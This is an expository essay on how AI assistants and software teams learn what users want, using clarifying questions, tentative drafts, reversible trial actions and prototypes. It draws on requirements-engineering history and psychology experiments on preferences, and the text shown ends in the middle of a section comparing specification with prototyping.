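# Tentative drafts and reversible trial actions as ways of finding out what users want

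## Wants that are hard to state, and the idea of showing a guess

Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants. Software analysts, reference librarians and designers use it with clients who arrive with incomplete requests. AI assistants now face the same problem, because people give them instructions in ordinary language and let them edit documents, run programs and move files. An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can ask. It can also show its best guess as a draft, or try it out where the user can reverse it, and learn from the reaction.

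A user might ask an assistant with access to her company's storage to "sort out our team's shared project folder." The folder holds several years of contracts, invoices and photographs, and six people use it. The assistant might ask a clarifying question, meaning one asked before it shows any version of the result, such as whether to organize the files by client or by year. It might show her a new folder tree without changing any files. It might copy the folder, rearrange the copy and invite her to look through it. Or it might move the real files and give her an undo button.

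Each of these replies requires something different from the user. To answer the question, she has to describe an arrangement she may never have thought about. She can judge the tree by looking at it. She can use the copy to do an ordinary task, such as finding last spring's invoices, and notice where she looks first. Once the real files have moved, the test also affects her five colleagues, whether or not anyone has told them about it.

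### Three reasons why a request is incomplete

Sometimes the user knows what she needs but has not said it. Her accounting software might read invoices from a particular subfolder, which therefore has to stay where it is, but it never occurred to her to mention this. A single clarifying question can bring this out if the assistant thinks to ask the right one, such as "Does any other program use these files?" Questions work less well when people withhold information deliberately. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a one-page paper from requirements engineering, the branch of software work that establishes what a system must do, notes that people may hold knowledge back for personal advantage as well as by oversight. A team member who hopes to keep part of the shared folder for private use will probably not say so when the assistant asks.

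Sometimes the user knows what she wants but cannot put it into words. She can find any file in seconds and spot a misplaced one at a glance, yet if the assistant asked her for the rule, she would give one that doesn't fit half the files. Asking about her purpose may work better. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, which drew on taped interviews with specialist librarians in the 1960s, reported that people at the enquiry desk frequently could not define what they wanted but could discuss why they needed it. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned out to concern a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. If the assistant asks why the folder needs sorting now and learns that auditors arrive in March, it can infer a good deal about the arrangement she wants without a stated rule.

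Taylor explained the gap by the stages a need passes through as it becomes a question. It begins as a vague dissatisfaction, then becomes a rambling description in the person's head, a formal statement, and finally what he called the compromised need, which the person has recast to suit what the library's files can deliver. The librarian's skill lies in working back from the compromised need to the earlier stages. "Sort out the folder" may be a compromised need too. Perhaps the user is bothered that two versions of one contract are in circulation, and she has translated this into a job she believes software can do.

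A want can also be unformed, meaning that the user does not yet have a specific preference to state. Nobody on the team, for example, has ever considered whether finished projects should sit beside live ones. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the neutral result wrong and asks for a "unique tone". When the model asks which tone, the person cannot say. An emotional version feels like too much and a toned-down one too distant. It takes several more turns for the person to arrive at a wish for something restrained but still personally revealing.

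Kim and colleagues give this a formal model. Let $I_t$ be the set of wants that the user has formed by turn $t$ of a conversation, and $R(I_t)$ the set of more specific wants that she has not formed but would adopt if they came up. After the assistant's response $r_t$, her wants become

$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{\, I' \in R(I_t) : \phi(r_t, I') = 1 \,\}$$

where $\phi$ equals 1 if the response asks directly about the want $I'$ or contains something that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. In the folder case $I_0$ might hold only "tidier", while $R(I_0)$ contains "grouped by client" and "no more than two levels deep". The user can state only what is already in $I_t$. So "how would you like it arranged?" leaves her where she was, while "would you like it by client?" moves her forward, and so does a tree with the clients' names on it. A question that names a concrete option thus does some of the work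 of a draft. What fails, on this account, is the open question that leaves the user to supply the option herself.

Kim and colleagues built their model's assumptions about people into a user simulator, a program (here a language model) that plays the user in an experiment. The failure of open questions is one of those assumptions, so the simulator's behaviour is not evidence that real people fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues also concede that they treat wants as latent, meaning already present but unexpressed, whereas some users start with no direction and construct their wants during the exchange. An assistant has more influence over what such users end up wanting. Users in Kim and colleagues' model also cannot change their minds, because a want that has entered $I_t$ never leaves it.

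An assistant cannot easily tell these cases apart. A user who replies "whatever you think is best" may be busy, be unable to explain what they want, or have no preference. A single request usually mixes all of these. The user of the shared folder, for example, has an unstated constraint about invoices, a sense of where things belong that she could not explain, and no opinion about finished projects.

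### Guess, show or try, correction, revised guess

Showing a guess is a loop of four steps. The assistant guesses what the user wants, based on the request and whatever else it can see, such as that most of the file names begin with a client's name. It shows the guess or tries it out. The user responds with a correction, which here means any reaction that carries information about the guess, whether an edit, a comment, a choice among versions, an undo or a rejection. The assistant revises its guess, and the loop repeats.

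Suppose the first tree groups everything by client, four levels deep. The user drags the "Templates" folder to the top and writes "too many levels". The assistant flattens the tree to two levels. It also moves the company logos to the top, though she never mentioned them, because it infers from her edit that she wants shared material within easy reach. That inference may be wrong, and she can reject it in the next round.

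One of Taylor's librarians recalled a similar exchange with an engineer who had said he was interested in "contact terminals". The librarian offered the spring type that goes into plugs and jacks, but the engineer said no and brought up binding posts. The librarian then asked if he meant soldered terminals, and he said no, the wrapped type. Both guesses were wrong, but with each "no" the engineer gave a new detail. Taylor wrote that the librarian may at some stage need to break off, make a brief search and come back with "Is this what you mean?", so that the inquirer has actual results to react to.

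The loop depends on people finding it easier to judge an example than to describe what they want, a claim that psychologists have tested. It also takes up the user's time, so the assistant has to consider the value of information, which is how much knowing an answer would improve the expected outcome. If nine in ten file names begin with a client's name, asking whether to sort by client has little value. Asking whether duplicates may go in the bin has much more, since a wrong guess could destroy something. Showing an example also risks fixation, where the user stays close to that example even when better options exist. An open question mostly avoids this risk.

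### Drafts and trial actions

A tentative draft is a best-guess version of all or part of the result, which the assistant shows so that the user can correct it. Showing a draft changes nothing else, so if the user closes the window on the proposed folder tree, every file is where it was. A trial action is one that the assistant carries out to see whether the user wants its effects, and that can be undone if she does not. Moving the real files is a trial action. So is rearranging the copy, but there the effects stay in a sandbox, which is a copy or closed environment where actions do not affect the real thing. A prototype, which is a partial or rough version of a product built to learn from people's reactions, can be either a draft or a trial. For example, a sketch of a screen works as a draft, and a pilot system that a department uses for a week works as a trial.

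Trial actions differ widely in how reversible they are. An undo button that returns every file to its old place performs a rollback, the exact restoration of an earlier state. But if the storage service has already emailed the whole team about four hundred moved files, the assistant can't recall those emails and can only send another message to explain. This is compensation, a later action that offsets an effect that can't be erased.

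For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. Participants acknowledged that people often don't know clearly what they want when a project begins. On a short task, they can find out by trial and error because results come back in seconds. When the work takes hours or days, trial and error becomes impractical, so people try to anticipate every ambiguity in their written instructions.

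Petridis and colleagues propose two remedies. The assistant could produce a rough draft, such as an outline or one finished paragraph, to help the user discover what outcome she wants. It could also do a test run, a small version of the whole job, to show her how it will go about the work. In their example, the assistant starts a literature review with only a few papers, finds that it can't access an important repository, and falls back on another. The user sees this and changes her instructions before the full job starts. A test run on the shared folder might cover a single client's files. It could reveal a subfolder that the assistant has no permission to open, or a spreadsheet whose links break when it is moved, and a folder tree on a screen would show neither problem. Petridis and colleagues present both remedies as design hypotheses, which they have not built or evaluated. Their participants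 were early adopters at a large technology company who wrote instructions without running them.

### "I'll know it when I see it"

Software engineers use the acronym IKIWISI, "I'll know it when I see it," for users who cannot say in advance what they want. Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, discussed the problem in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (2000). He named it, along with ready-made commercial software and the pace of change in information technology, as one of three developments that had unsettled the old practice of fixing complete requirements before any design began. In the typical case described in his *Spiral Development* (2000), an analyst asks users what screen layout they need for a new decision-support system, and they generally answer, "I can't tell you, but I'll know it when I see it." His remedy was to develop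 prototypes, requirements and system design side by side.

Boehm also described a case in which users stated a precise want that proved misleading. In the early 1980s the contractor TRW agreed to build an information system for more than a thousand users at a large government organisation. Relying largely on surveys of user needs and an oversimplified performance analysis, the parties wrote a response time of under one second into the contract. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the designers found that only a custom system with more than 25 super-minicomputers could respond that quickly, at a cost of nearly $100 million. Customer and contractor then built a prototype of the interface and found that a four-second response satisfied users 90 percent of the time. A four-second system would cost $30 million. This is a single case, and Boehm was arguing for a method he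 had developed at TRW, but it extends the problem beyond users who can't say what they want to users whose stated requirement is far stricter than what they need.

Fred Brooks claimed more broadly, in a passage that appears in INNOQ's *The Mythical Man Month* (2004), that no client, even with an engineer's help, can specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. Boehm was more guarded. He held that failing to write down the requirements first is itself a risk to the project when people can know them in advance, they are stable, low in risk and acceptable to everyone concerned, the design is well understood, and there is enough time to proceed in sequence.

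### Teitelman's "Do What I Mean"

Warren Teitelman built an early program that guessed what its user meant while he was working at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He called it DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", and it was part of the firm's version of the programming language Lisp, the forerunner of Interlisp. Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates DWIM to 1968, but Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* dates it to 1970. *History of Interlisp* traces the idea to a night he spent at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. He reasoned that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, so the computer might as well do the same.

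*Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) described how DWIM handled mistakes. If the user mistyped the command DEFINE, the system printed its guess at the intended word and continued. If the mistake was inside the user's program, the system displayed its proposed change and waited for approval, but made the change if the user did not respond within an interval she could set. By Teitelman's later account, the closeness of the match also mattered, and DWIM corrected a doubled or transposed letter without approval but offered looser matches as suggestions. The user could undo any wrong correction.

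The undo facility covered far more than spelling. Each undoable operation saved enough information to reverse its effects. A programmer who had removed a property from every item on the wrong list could restore it with one command and repeat the removal on the right list with another. She could also reverse one early step and keep everything she had done since. Undoing could itself be undone, so she could switch a data structure between two states and examine each. Teitelman argued that this let people experiment without first thinking through all the implications. He expected the objection that it would encourage sloppy habits. He replied that critics had said the same of interactive computing in general, and that people who no longer had to anticipate every consequence usually paid more attention to the problem's conceptual difficulties. He published counts of how often people used the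 commands, but no comparison with programmers working without them.

Despite its name, DWIM dealt only with slips, in which the programmer had a definite intention but the wrong characters reached the machine. *DWIM*, a chapter of the Interlisp manual, limits the facility to errors that another Lisp programmer could correct without knowing what the program was for. Undo was also useful to programmers who did not yet know what they wanted. A programmer who had not decided between two arrangements of her data could try one, reverse it and try the other.

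## Why people can judge an example more easily than describe what they want

The user of the shared folder has to think of the features that matter, decide what she prefers for each, and put it into words before she can describe the arrangement she wants. She can judge a proposed folder tree by reacting to the features in front of her. Psychologists have offered several explanations for why judging should be easier. Some have better evidence than others, and they have different consequences for an assistant.

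### Recognition and recall

Recall means producing something from memory with few cues. Recognition is usually easier because the thing itself serves as a cue. If the assistant asks the user what the shared folder should contain, she may not think of equipment warranties, but she sees at once that they belong in it when the draft folder tree includes one called "Warranties". The draft gives her no such cue for categories it leaves out.

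People can also recognize their own standards of judgement when they cannot state them well. *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a 2014 critical review by Newell and Shanks, describes a long line of research comparing how much experts say they rely on each piece of information with how much their decisions actually depend on it. Among 13 stockbrokers picking stocks, the correlation between the two was only 0.34. Harries and colleagues (2000) used a recognition test instead. General practitioners decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts, one of which displayed the weights behind that doctor's own decisions, and asked for the three closest matches. The doctors' choices included the right chart 48 percent of the time, compared with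 the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The doctors showed some self-knowledge when asked to recognize their own chart, though about half still failed to pick it out. The charts summarized a policy rather than giving examples of its results, so a question that names concrete options may have some of the same benefit as a draft.

### Taste and skill without words

Much skill is tacit, which means people can use it without being able to explain it. Psychologists have studied this with artificial grammars. Volunteers study strings of items that follow hidden rules, and can often respond correctly to new strings even though they cannot describe the rules. One explanation is that they have learned the rules unconsciously. Newell and Shanks prefer a simpler explanation, that volunteers compare each new string with whole strings they remember, or pick up small partial rules.

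If that account also holds for folders, the user may judge a folder tree by how much it resembles folders she has found easy to work with. She would then store her knowledge as examples, not as a rule that a better question could uncover, so she would find it easier to judge an example.

People can put some apparently tacit knowledge into words when they are questioned better. Newell and Shanks cite Ikomi and Guion (2000), who used structured interviews to find out how flight instructors made their judgements. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the policy they described predicted their judgements better than weights calculated from their past decisions did. Similarly, in *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) found that many of the eight people they studied, all intensive users of language models at work, lacked the vocabulary to say what they wanted from a chat interface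 until the session prompted them to reflect. The sessions combined walkthroughs of their work, sketches of an ideal tool and reactions to early designs, so the study cannot show which of these helped.

### The reasons people give

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often misreport what caused their own judgements, and can explain them hardly better than an onlooker could. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on confabulation (giving an explanation without really having one, with no intent to deceive), describes their best-known demonstration. People chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to take the pair furthest to the right, but no one gave position as a reason. A user's explanation of why she prefers one folder tree could be just as mistaken.

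Newell and Shanks think the stockings experiment shows less than this. Shoppers generally look along a row from left to right. If each shopper follows the rule "prefer the current pair if its quality is no worse than the last one's", she will choose the rightmost of several identical pairs, and she reports her rule correctly when she says she chose on quality. Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. A user's reasons are therefore worth hearing, even if they are incomplete.

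Wilson went on to test whether giving reasons can spoil the judgement itself. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams. Trained tasters had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, a journal of filmed laboratory methods. After tasting, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote down why they had chosen their university major. Then everyone rated the jams. The ratings correlated 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking among students who had not analysed the jams, and 0.11 among those who had.

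Wilson and Schooler also studied 243 students choosing university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. The students who rated every attribute also distinguished less sharply between courses. Similarly, an assistant that asks a user about each feature of a draft might get lukewarm answers and miss her strong first reaction.

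Someone who enjoys a jam that experts rank low has not made a mistake, so agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of a good choice. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore measured how satisfied people were with their choices. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break." About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter then dropped their answers in a wastebasket. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman rated the posters and was unexpectedly allowed to take one home. The experimenter left the room while she chose.

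Of the women who had not given reasons, 95 percent took a poster of a painting, compared with 64 percent of those who had. An average of 25 days later, an experimenter who did not know which women had given reasons phoned to ask whether the poster was on the wall, whether they meant to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a standardized scale combining the answers, the women who had not given reasons averaged 0.26 and those who had averaged −0.26, although both groups had liked their posters equally on the day they chose them.

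Wilson and colleagues suggest that the women wrote down the reasons that were easy to put into words. The women found about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although hardly anyone in the control group wanted one. The attitude each woman expressed in her reasons then closely matched her ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93. Weeks later the reasons had faded and her usual taste had returned. Satisfaction dropped most among women who had taken few art courses, though the difference fell short of statistical significance. Wilson and colleagues expected no such problem with a can opener, because the reasons that come to mind for liking one are probably the true ones.

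Both experiments have weaknesses. The psychologists Newell and Shanks note in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book in The MIT Press Reader, that most of the jam tasters tried all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have been working from a blurred memory. Five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but five people are too few to settle the question. The poster study rests on 40 telephone calls, only six of which reached women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster.

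The failed replications that critics usually cite tested a bolder claim by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, that people choose better between complex options if a distracting task keeps them from thinking about the choice. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* reports several experiments that found no such benefit. The MIT Press Reader describes a larger experiment, with almost 400 participants, in which about 60 percent picked the best option whether or not they had deliberated. These failures count against the advice to stop thinking, but Wilson's experiments tested a different question, whether explaining a preference changes it.

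In both of Wilson's experiments, people had tasted the jams or seen the posters before giving reasons, so neither experiment compared judging an example with describing a want. They do suggest that if an assistant shows a draft and asks for the user's reaction before her reasons, it at least records the reaction before giving reasons can alter it. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that people can attend to a feeling without disturbing it, as long as they don't try to explain it. So "Does this feel right?" may be a safer first question than "Why do you prefer this one?"

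### Preferences built at the moment of choice

This assumes that the user already has a preference to recognize or misreport. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct a preference only when a choice requires one. On this view, an example helps the user form her preference. She has had no reason to weigh a tidy list against quick access to old work until she sees finished projects beside active ones.

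*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people learn their own preferences partly as they learn other people's, by observing choices and inferring the reasons behind them. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports experiments in which participants' liking for faces shifted after they made choices whose outcomes were actually random. This happened when they were asked to choose the face they preferred, but not when they were asked to choose the rounder face or the one they liked less. The shift persisted after participants understood that chance had determined the outcome. A user who picks one of two folder trees almost at random may therefore come to prefer it, and the assistant would take her growing approval as a sign that it had guessed well.

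Reactions to a proposal can also express preferences that people already hold. In the experiments reported in *This outcome feels right!*, participants rated some options, and in a later session a coin flip determined which one was suggested to them. They felt better about the suggestion when it matched the option they had rated higher. But their final decisions agreed no better with their earlier ratings than the decisions of people who had no coin did. A tentative proposal adds least when people have already considered the options and formed a view, as these participants had.

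### Criteria that change during grading

Developers who build products on language models face the same difficulty when they check the output. A model can produce thousands of answers, so they write automatic tests, which requires knowing what counts as a good answer. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool built to help with this. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer edits. The developer then marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that agree best with those marks. Nine practitioners tried it on a task where a model had to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets.

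The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, at first marked an output as bad if it listed anything that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to decide for the first time whether that mattered. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

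Only two of the nine participants chose to grade outputs before setting any criteria, and both found it useful. One who had skipped that step thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The model's suggested criteria also helped. Eight participants were pleasantly surprised that the list reflected what they wanted, and one said it relieved writer's block. They had all glanced over the outputs by then, so they had examples fresh in mind when they recognized what they wanted in the list.

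Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. That is a broad claim to base on a study of nine volunteers that used a task supplied by the researchers and had no comparison group. The change from "all" to "most" is also ambiguous. The two participants may have discovered that their original rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered the standard to what this model could do.

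Later work has found similar changes without resolving that ambiguity. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) tracked step by step how people using another tool, EvalAssist, changed their criteria. Some made theirs more precise, for instance by defining "Inclusive" and "Not Inclusive" for a task about emails, while others broadened a scale to cover more cultural practices. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that both subject experts and lay users revised their criteria after seeing outputs. They more often added points about formatting and readability, while some other themes became less common. The paper explicitly raises the question of whether this is genuine drift or a response to the peculiarities of those outputs. One way to find out would be to show two groups different outputs for the same task. If both arrived at the same criteria, they were probably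 discovering what they wanted.

### What a look can settle, and what needs a trial

Readers can easily see the formatting of a draft, but other features of a result are not visible in this way. Economists who study how buyers learn about goods distinguish search, experience and credence qualities. A buyer can check a search quality by inspecting the good before purchase, but can judge an experience quality only by using the good. A credence quality is hard to judge even after use, so the buyer has to take it largely on trust.

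| Kind of quality | Example from the shared folder | How the user can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Whether the clients' names are at the top level | She looks at the draft tree |
| Experience | Whether colleagues can file a new contract without hesitating | They work in a copy for a few days |
| Credence | Whether the folder still holds every record that tax law requires | Someone who knows the rules checks it |

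The distinction predicts when a tentative draft will be enough. If the user cares mostly about how the folder is laid out, the assistant can show her a tree and rely on her reaction. Her opinion of the same tree is weak evidence about daily use, because an arrangement that looks neat may still make people stop and think each time they save a file. Finding that out requires a trial action that includes the tasks that matter. Boehm's users, for example, needed a prototype to learn that they could accept a slower system than they had asked for.

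Neither method helps much with the tax records. The user could approve the tree and work in the new folder for a year without noticing a missing receipt, since nothing would go wrong until an inspector asked for it. The assistant therefore can't judge from her satisfaction whether the records are complete. It would do better to compare the files with a list of required documents, or to ask her who in the company knows the rules.

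The same feature can belong to different categories for different people. An accountant might see from the tree alone that the payroll records are missing, which turns a credence quality into a search quality. Many wants also involve more than one kind of quality. A buyer can see a poster's colours in the shop, but she learns whether she enjoys living with it only after it has been on her wall for some weeks. So a first look could have misled some of the women in Wilson's study even without the effect of giving reasons.

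### Judgements that move with the presentation

A person may find an example easy to judge and still judge it differently in another setting. The textbook case is preference reversal. People offered two bets often choose the one with a good chance of a modest prize, yet demand a higher price to sell the one with a small chance of a large prize. They rank the bets one way when choosing and the opposite way when pricing, so neither answer can be taken on its own as their true preference.

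People also judge options differently when they see them side by side instead of one at a time, because some features are hard to judge without a comparison. A user shown a single folder tree may not know whether four levels is a lot, so she may judge the tree by its clear names. If she sees it next to a two-level tree, the difference in depth is obvious and may decide her choice. Which way of showing the options serves her better depends on what she will notice later. In daily work she will have only one tree and nothing to compare it with, but the extra clicks may still annoy her.

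People can even fail to notice when the option they chose is swapped for another. Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the samples, and then had them explain their choice. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the same effect with photographs, in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. If an assistant shows a user a revised tree and she says "yes, that's the one I liked", it should not assume that she noticed the revisions.

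Whether people pick what they want or remove what they don't also affects the result. In *When You Choose but Not Lose*, people chose which of 14 settings a washing machine should have. Those who circled the settings they wanted ended up with 7.73 on average, while those who crossed out the ones they did not want kept 11.21. A user who deletes folders from a full draft tree may likewise end up with more folders than one who adds them to an empty tree. Both groups in the study liked their washing machines equally well, so asking the user afterwards whether she is satisfied might not reveal that the procedure influenced the result.

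## What experiments with prototypes have found

Supporters of prototypes often claim both that building one leads to a better product and that it brings out wants that a written specification missed. Either claim can be true without the other. A team trying out its own prototype may improve the product by fixing a clumsy menu, without learning anything new about the client. A client may realize from a prototype that she wants something quite different, but the project may run out of money before anyone builds it. Most experiments have measured the quality of the product. The evidence about missed wants comes mainly from accounts of single projects.

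### Seven student teams

*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared the two approaches in a graduate course at UCLA in 1982. Seven teams of two or three students spent ten weeks building the same program, an interactive version of COCOMO, which is a model for estimating the cost of a software project. Four teams presented a requirements specification in week three and a design specification in week six. The other three wrote neither document but had to demonstrate a prototype in week five. All seven teams delivered a working program with manuals.

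Boehm and his co-authors tried out the finished programs together, then separately, and scored them on four criteria. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Average per team | Specifying (four teams) | Prototyping (three teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort in person-hours | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Lines of code per hour | 5.8 | 6.3 |
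| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 |

The prototyping teams put in about 45 percent less effort and wrote about 40 percent less code. Since both groups wrote roughly six lines an hour, the prototyping teams saved time by building less, which partly explains their lower score for functionality. Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of experiments on requirements work, report that when someone suggested a new feature, a specifying team would readily add a sentence to its document, while a prototyping team, which had a better idea of how much work the feature took, would agree to it only if time allowed.

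The four scores total 18.17 for the specifying teams and 18.23 for the prototyping teams, so neither approach produced better programs overall. The prototyped programs were easier to use and learn, while the specified ones did more and crashed less. Most students said they would rather maintain one of the prototyped programs, though they thought the specified ones were better designed.

The task probably favoured prototypes. Boehm had already published COCOMO's formulas and tables, so the teams did not have to work out the calculations, which took up only 5 to 7 percent of the code. They still had to design the user interface, which took up 67 percent of the code in the specified programs and 74 percent in the prototyped ones. This meant choosing, for example, between menus and typed commands, and deciding how someone would change one cost estimate among many. A team can learn a lot about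 such choices by trying a rough version. Mathiassen and colleagues similarly describe the task as only moderately complex but rather more uncertain. A payroll program, with plain screens and intricate tax rules, might have favoured the specifying teams.

Seven teams is also a very small sample. Seven teams can be divided into groups of four and three in 35 ways, so even if all three prototyping teams had beaten all four specifying teams on some measure, chance alone would produce that result once in 35 times. Kwan and Berry report that the difference in effort was statistically significant, but the teams differed in other ways. The prototyping teams were slightly smaller and averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 for the specifying teams. Members of the prototyping teams worked an average of about 139 hours each, roughly a third less than the average of about 212 hours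 for members of the specifying teams.

Individual ability could matter even more. Kwan and Berry mention a 1965 experiment in which one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience, so one exceptional student could have decided the result for a team of two. Kwan and Berry also report that the course leaders who scored the programs had earlier reviewed each team's documents or prototype. The leaders therefore probably knew which approach each team had used, which could have biased their scores.

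In 1990 Mathiassen and Stage had two student teams at Aalborg University build the same program using both approaches. The teams followed Boehm's spiral model, in which developers start each cycle by identifying the main risks, then choose a document or a prototype to reduce them. Their programs scored higher than those of both UCLA groups on all four criteria, with averages from 6.00 to 7.84. They scored highest on robustness, the prototyping teams' weakest point. But the mixed teams worked longer, averaging 743 person-hours, and had better computers and fewer competing courses. Two of the three people who scored their programs had also supervised the teams. Mathiassen and colleagues accept that these differences make the absolute scores hard to compare. Still, the results suggest that a team can use prototypes without giving up robustness.

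Neither experiment tested whether prototypes reveal wants that would otherwise be missed. The course leaders had decided what the program should do, and there was no client unsure of what they wanted. The UCLA results on ease of use support the claim that prototyping leads to better products, but those on functionality and robustness count against it.

### Commercial products and early feedback

Companies rarely pay to build the same product twice, so researchers studying commercial software usually have to compare different projects. In *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti (2001) studied 29 products from 17 Internet software companies. They used questionnaires and interviews to find out how much of each product's functionality was in place when customers first saw a prototype, when the developers first integrated the parts, and when outside users first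 tested it. Fourteen observers from magazines and websites judged each product against similar ones on the market.

Products that got market feedback earlier in development tended to receive higher ratings. So did products whose developers had spent more effort on the architecture, the overall structure that determines how easily a team can add or change parts later. Together with the developers' experience of earlier product generations, these factors accounted for 54.2 percent of the variation in quality. Early feedback is presumably more useful when a team can easily act on it, which would explain why architecture also mattered.

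The figures depend on what companies reported afterward. Kwan and Berry point out that "percentage of functionality" has no standard definition and is hard to measure. A manager whose product did well might also remember showing it to customers earlier than he did. And a capable team might release early and build a good product without the early release causing the product's quality.

Unlike the UCLA experiment, this study involved real customers, so it comes closer to testing whether early versions help developers find out what users want. But customers who try an early version report crashes as well as missing features. The ratings can't show whether a product improved because its developers learned what people wanted or because they had more time to fix faults.

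A later study, *Trade-offs between productivity and quality in selecting software development practices* (MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues, 2003), examined 29 software projects at Hewlett-Packard. It again used a questionnaire, but measured productivity in lines of code per day and quality by the defects customers reported in the first year. Projects with early prototypes had higher productivity and fewer defects. Projects with more complete requirements specifications also had higher productivity, but this link disappeared once the analysis took other practices into account. Kwan and Berry complain that the paper describes its statistics too briefly for readers to check them, and that the analysis may have missed ways the practices affect one another.

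A low defect count is also poor evidence that a product is what people want. If the assistant moved every file as planned and broke no links, the new folder would have no defects in this sense, but the team might still dislike it.

### The case for working out requirements first

Advocates of writing specifications first point to the cost of mistakes. Kwan and Berry cite an estimate that an error costs about 200 times as much to fix after delivery as during requirements work. They also reproduce figures that W. Gruhl collected at NASA headquarters for 25 projects, including the Hubble Space Telescope and Voyager. At the extremes, a project that spent 4 percent of its development cost on preliminary study could overrun by as much as 165 percent, while one that spent 23 percent could overrun by as little as 20 percent.

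Kwan and Berry offer two explanations and think both probably apply. Longer study may have produced better requirements and so fewer expensive errors. It may also have produced more realistic estimates, in which case the overruns shrank without the projects becoming cheaper. The figures support finding out early, by whatever method. They are not really evidence against prototypes, because a preliminary study includes comparing possible solutions and checking their feasibility, and engineers may build things to do that.

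People can sometimes improve a specification just by going over it again. Arnis Daugulis led a group writing requirements for a national power plant control system when the money to build it did not arrive. The analysts used the delay to revise their document twice. While writing the second version, they realized that a project based on the first would have been close to hopeless. For the third, they abandoned the plan to build the system from scratch and chose software that power plants elsewhere already used. The project stayed within budget, but the system started operating almost six months late, which Daugulis blamed partly on management.

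The WD-Pic project seems at first to be an even stronger argument for specifying. Lihua Ou was writing WD-Pic, a drawing program, for Berry, who co-wrote the survey. She planned to spend two months of a ten-month project on requirements and four on writing the program. Berry had her write the requirements as a user's manual and insisted that she get it right before coding. She spent almost five months on the manual, produced eleven versions, and worried that she could no longer finish on time. But design and coding then took only 2.4 months, and integration testing another 1.7. She finished on schedule and had time to adapt the program to Windows, which she had not planned to do.

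Ou's manual was a tentative draft, though, and Berry kept correcting it. Some of the revisions were extensive, which Kwan and Berry take as a sign of large misunderstandings between Ou and Berry. A manual may work better for this than a list of requirements, because the reader can follow what he would do and see at each step. Ou revised the manual four more times during coding and testing, so the eleven earlier versions had not settled everything.

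Berry could not operate the manual, so he could not learn from it how the program felt to use. But he already had some idea, because he had used prototypes of WD-Pic built by earlier students. Kwan and Berry acknowledge that this made him unusually sure of what he wanted, and that the case involves only one customer and one developer. The case supports postponing the final code until the customer has corrected something easier to change, though it does not show that a customer without Berry's experience could have managed with a manual alone.

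### Which wants each method brings out

Exact specification can uncover questions that a demonstration would probably miss. Two teams at British Aerospace specified the same security gateway, which decides whether to send messages over a secure or an insecure line. One used conventional methods, while the other also described the security functions in a formal language, a notation with mathematically precise rules. The conventional team put about 40 questions to the customer and the formal team about 60. By Kwan and Berry's percentages, the formal team asked roughly 19 questions about data and eight about exceptional conditions, while the conventional team asked roughly four and three.

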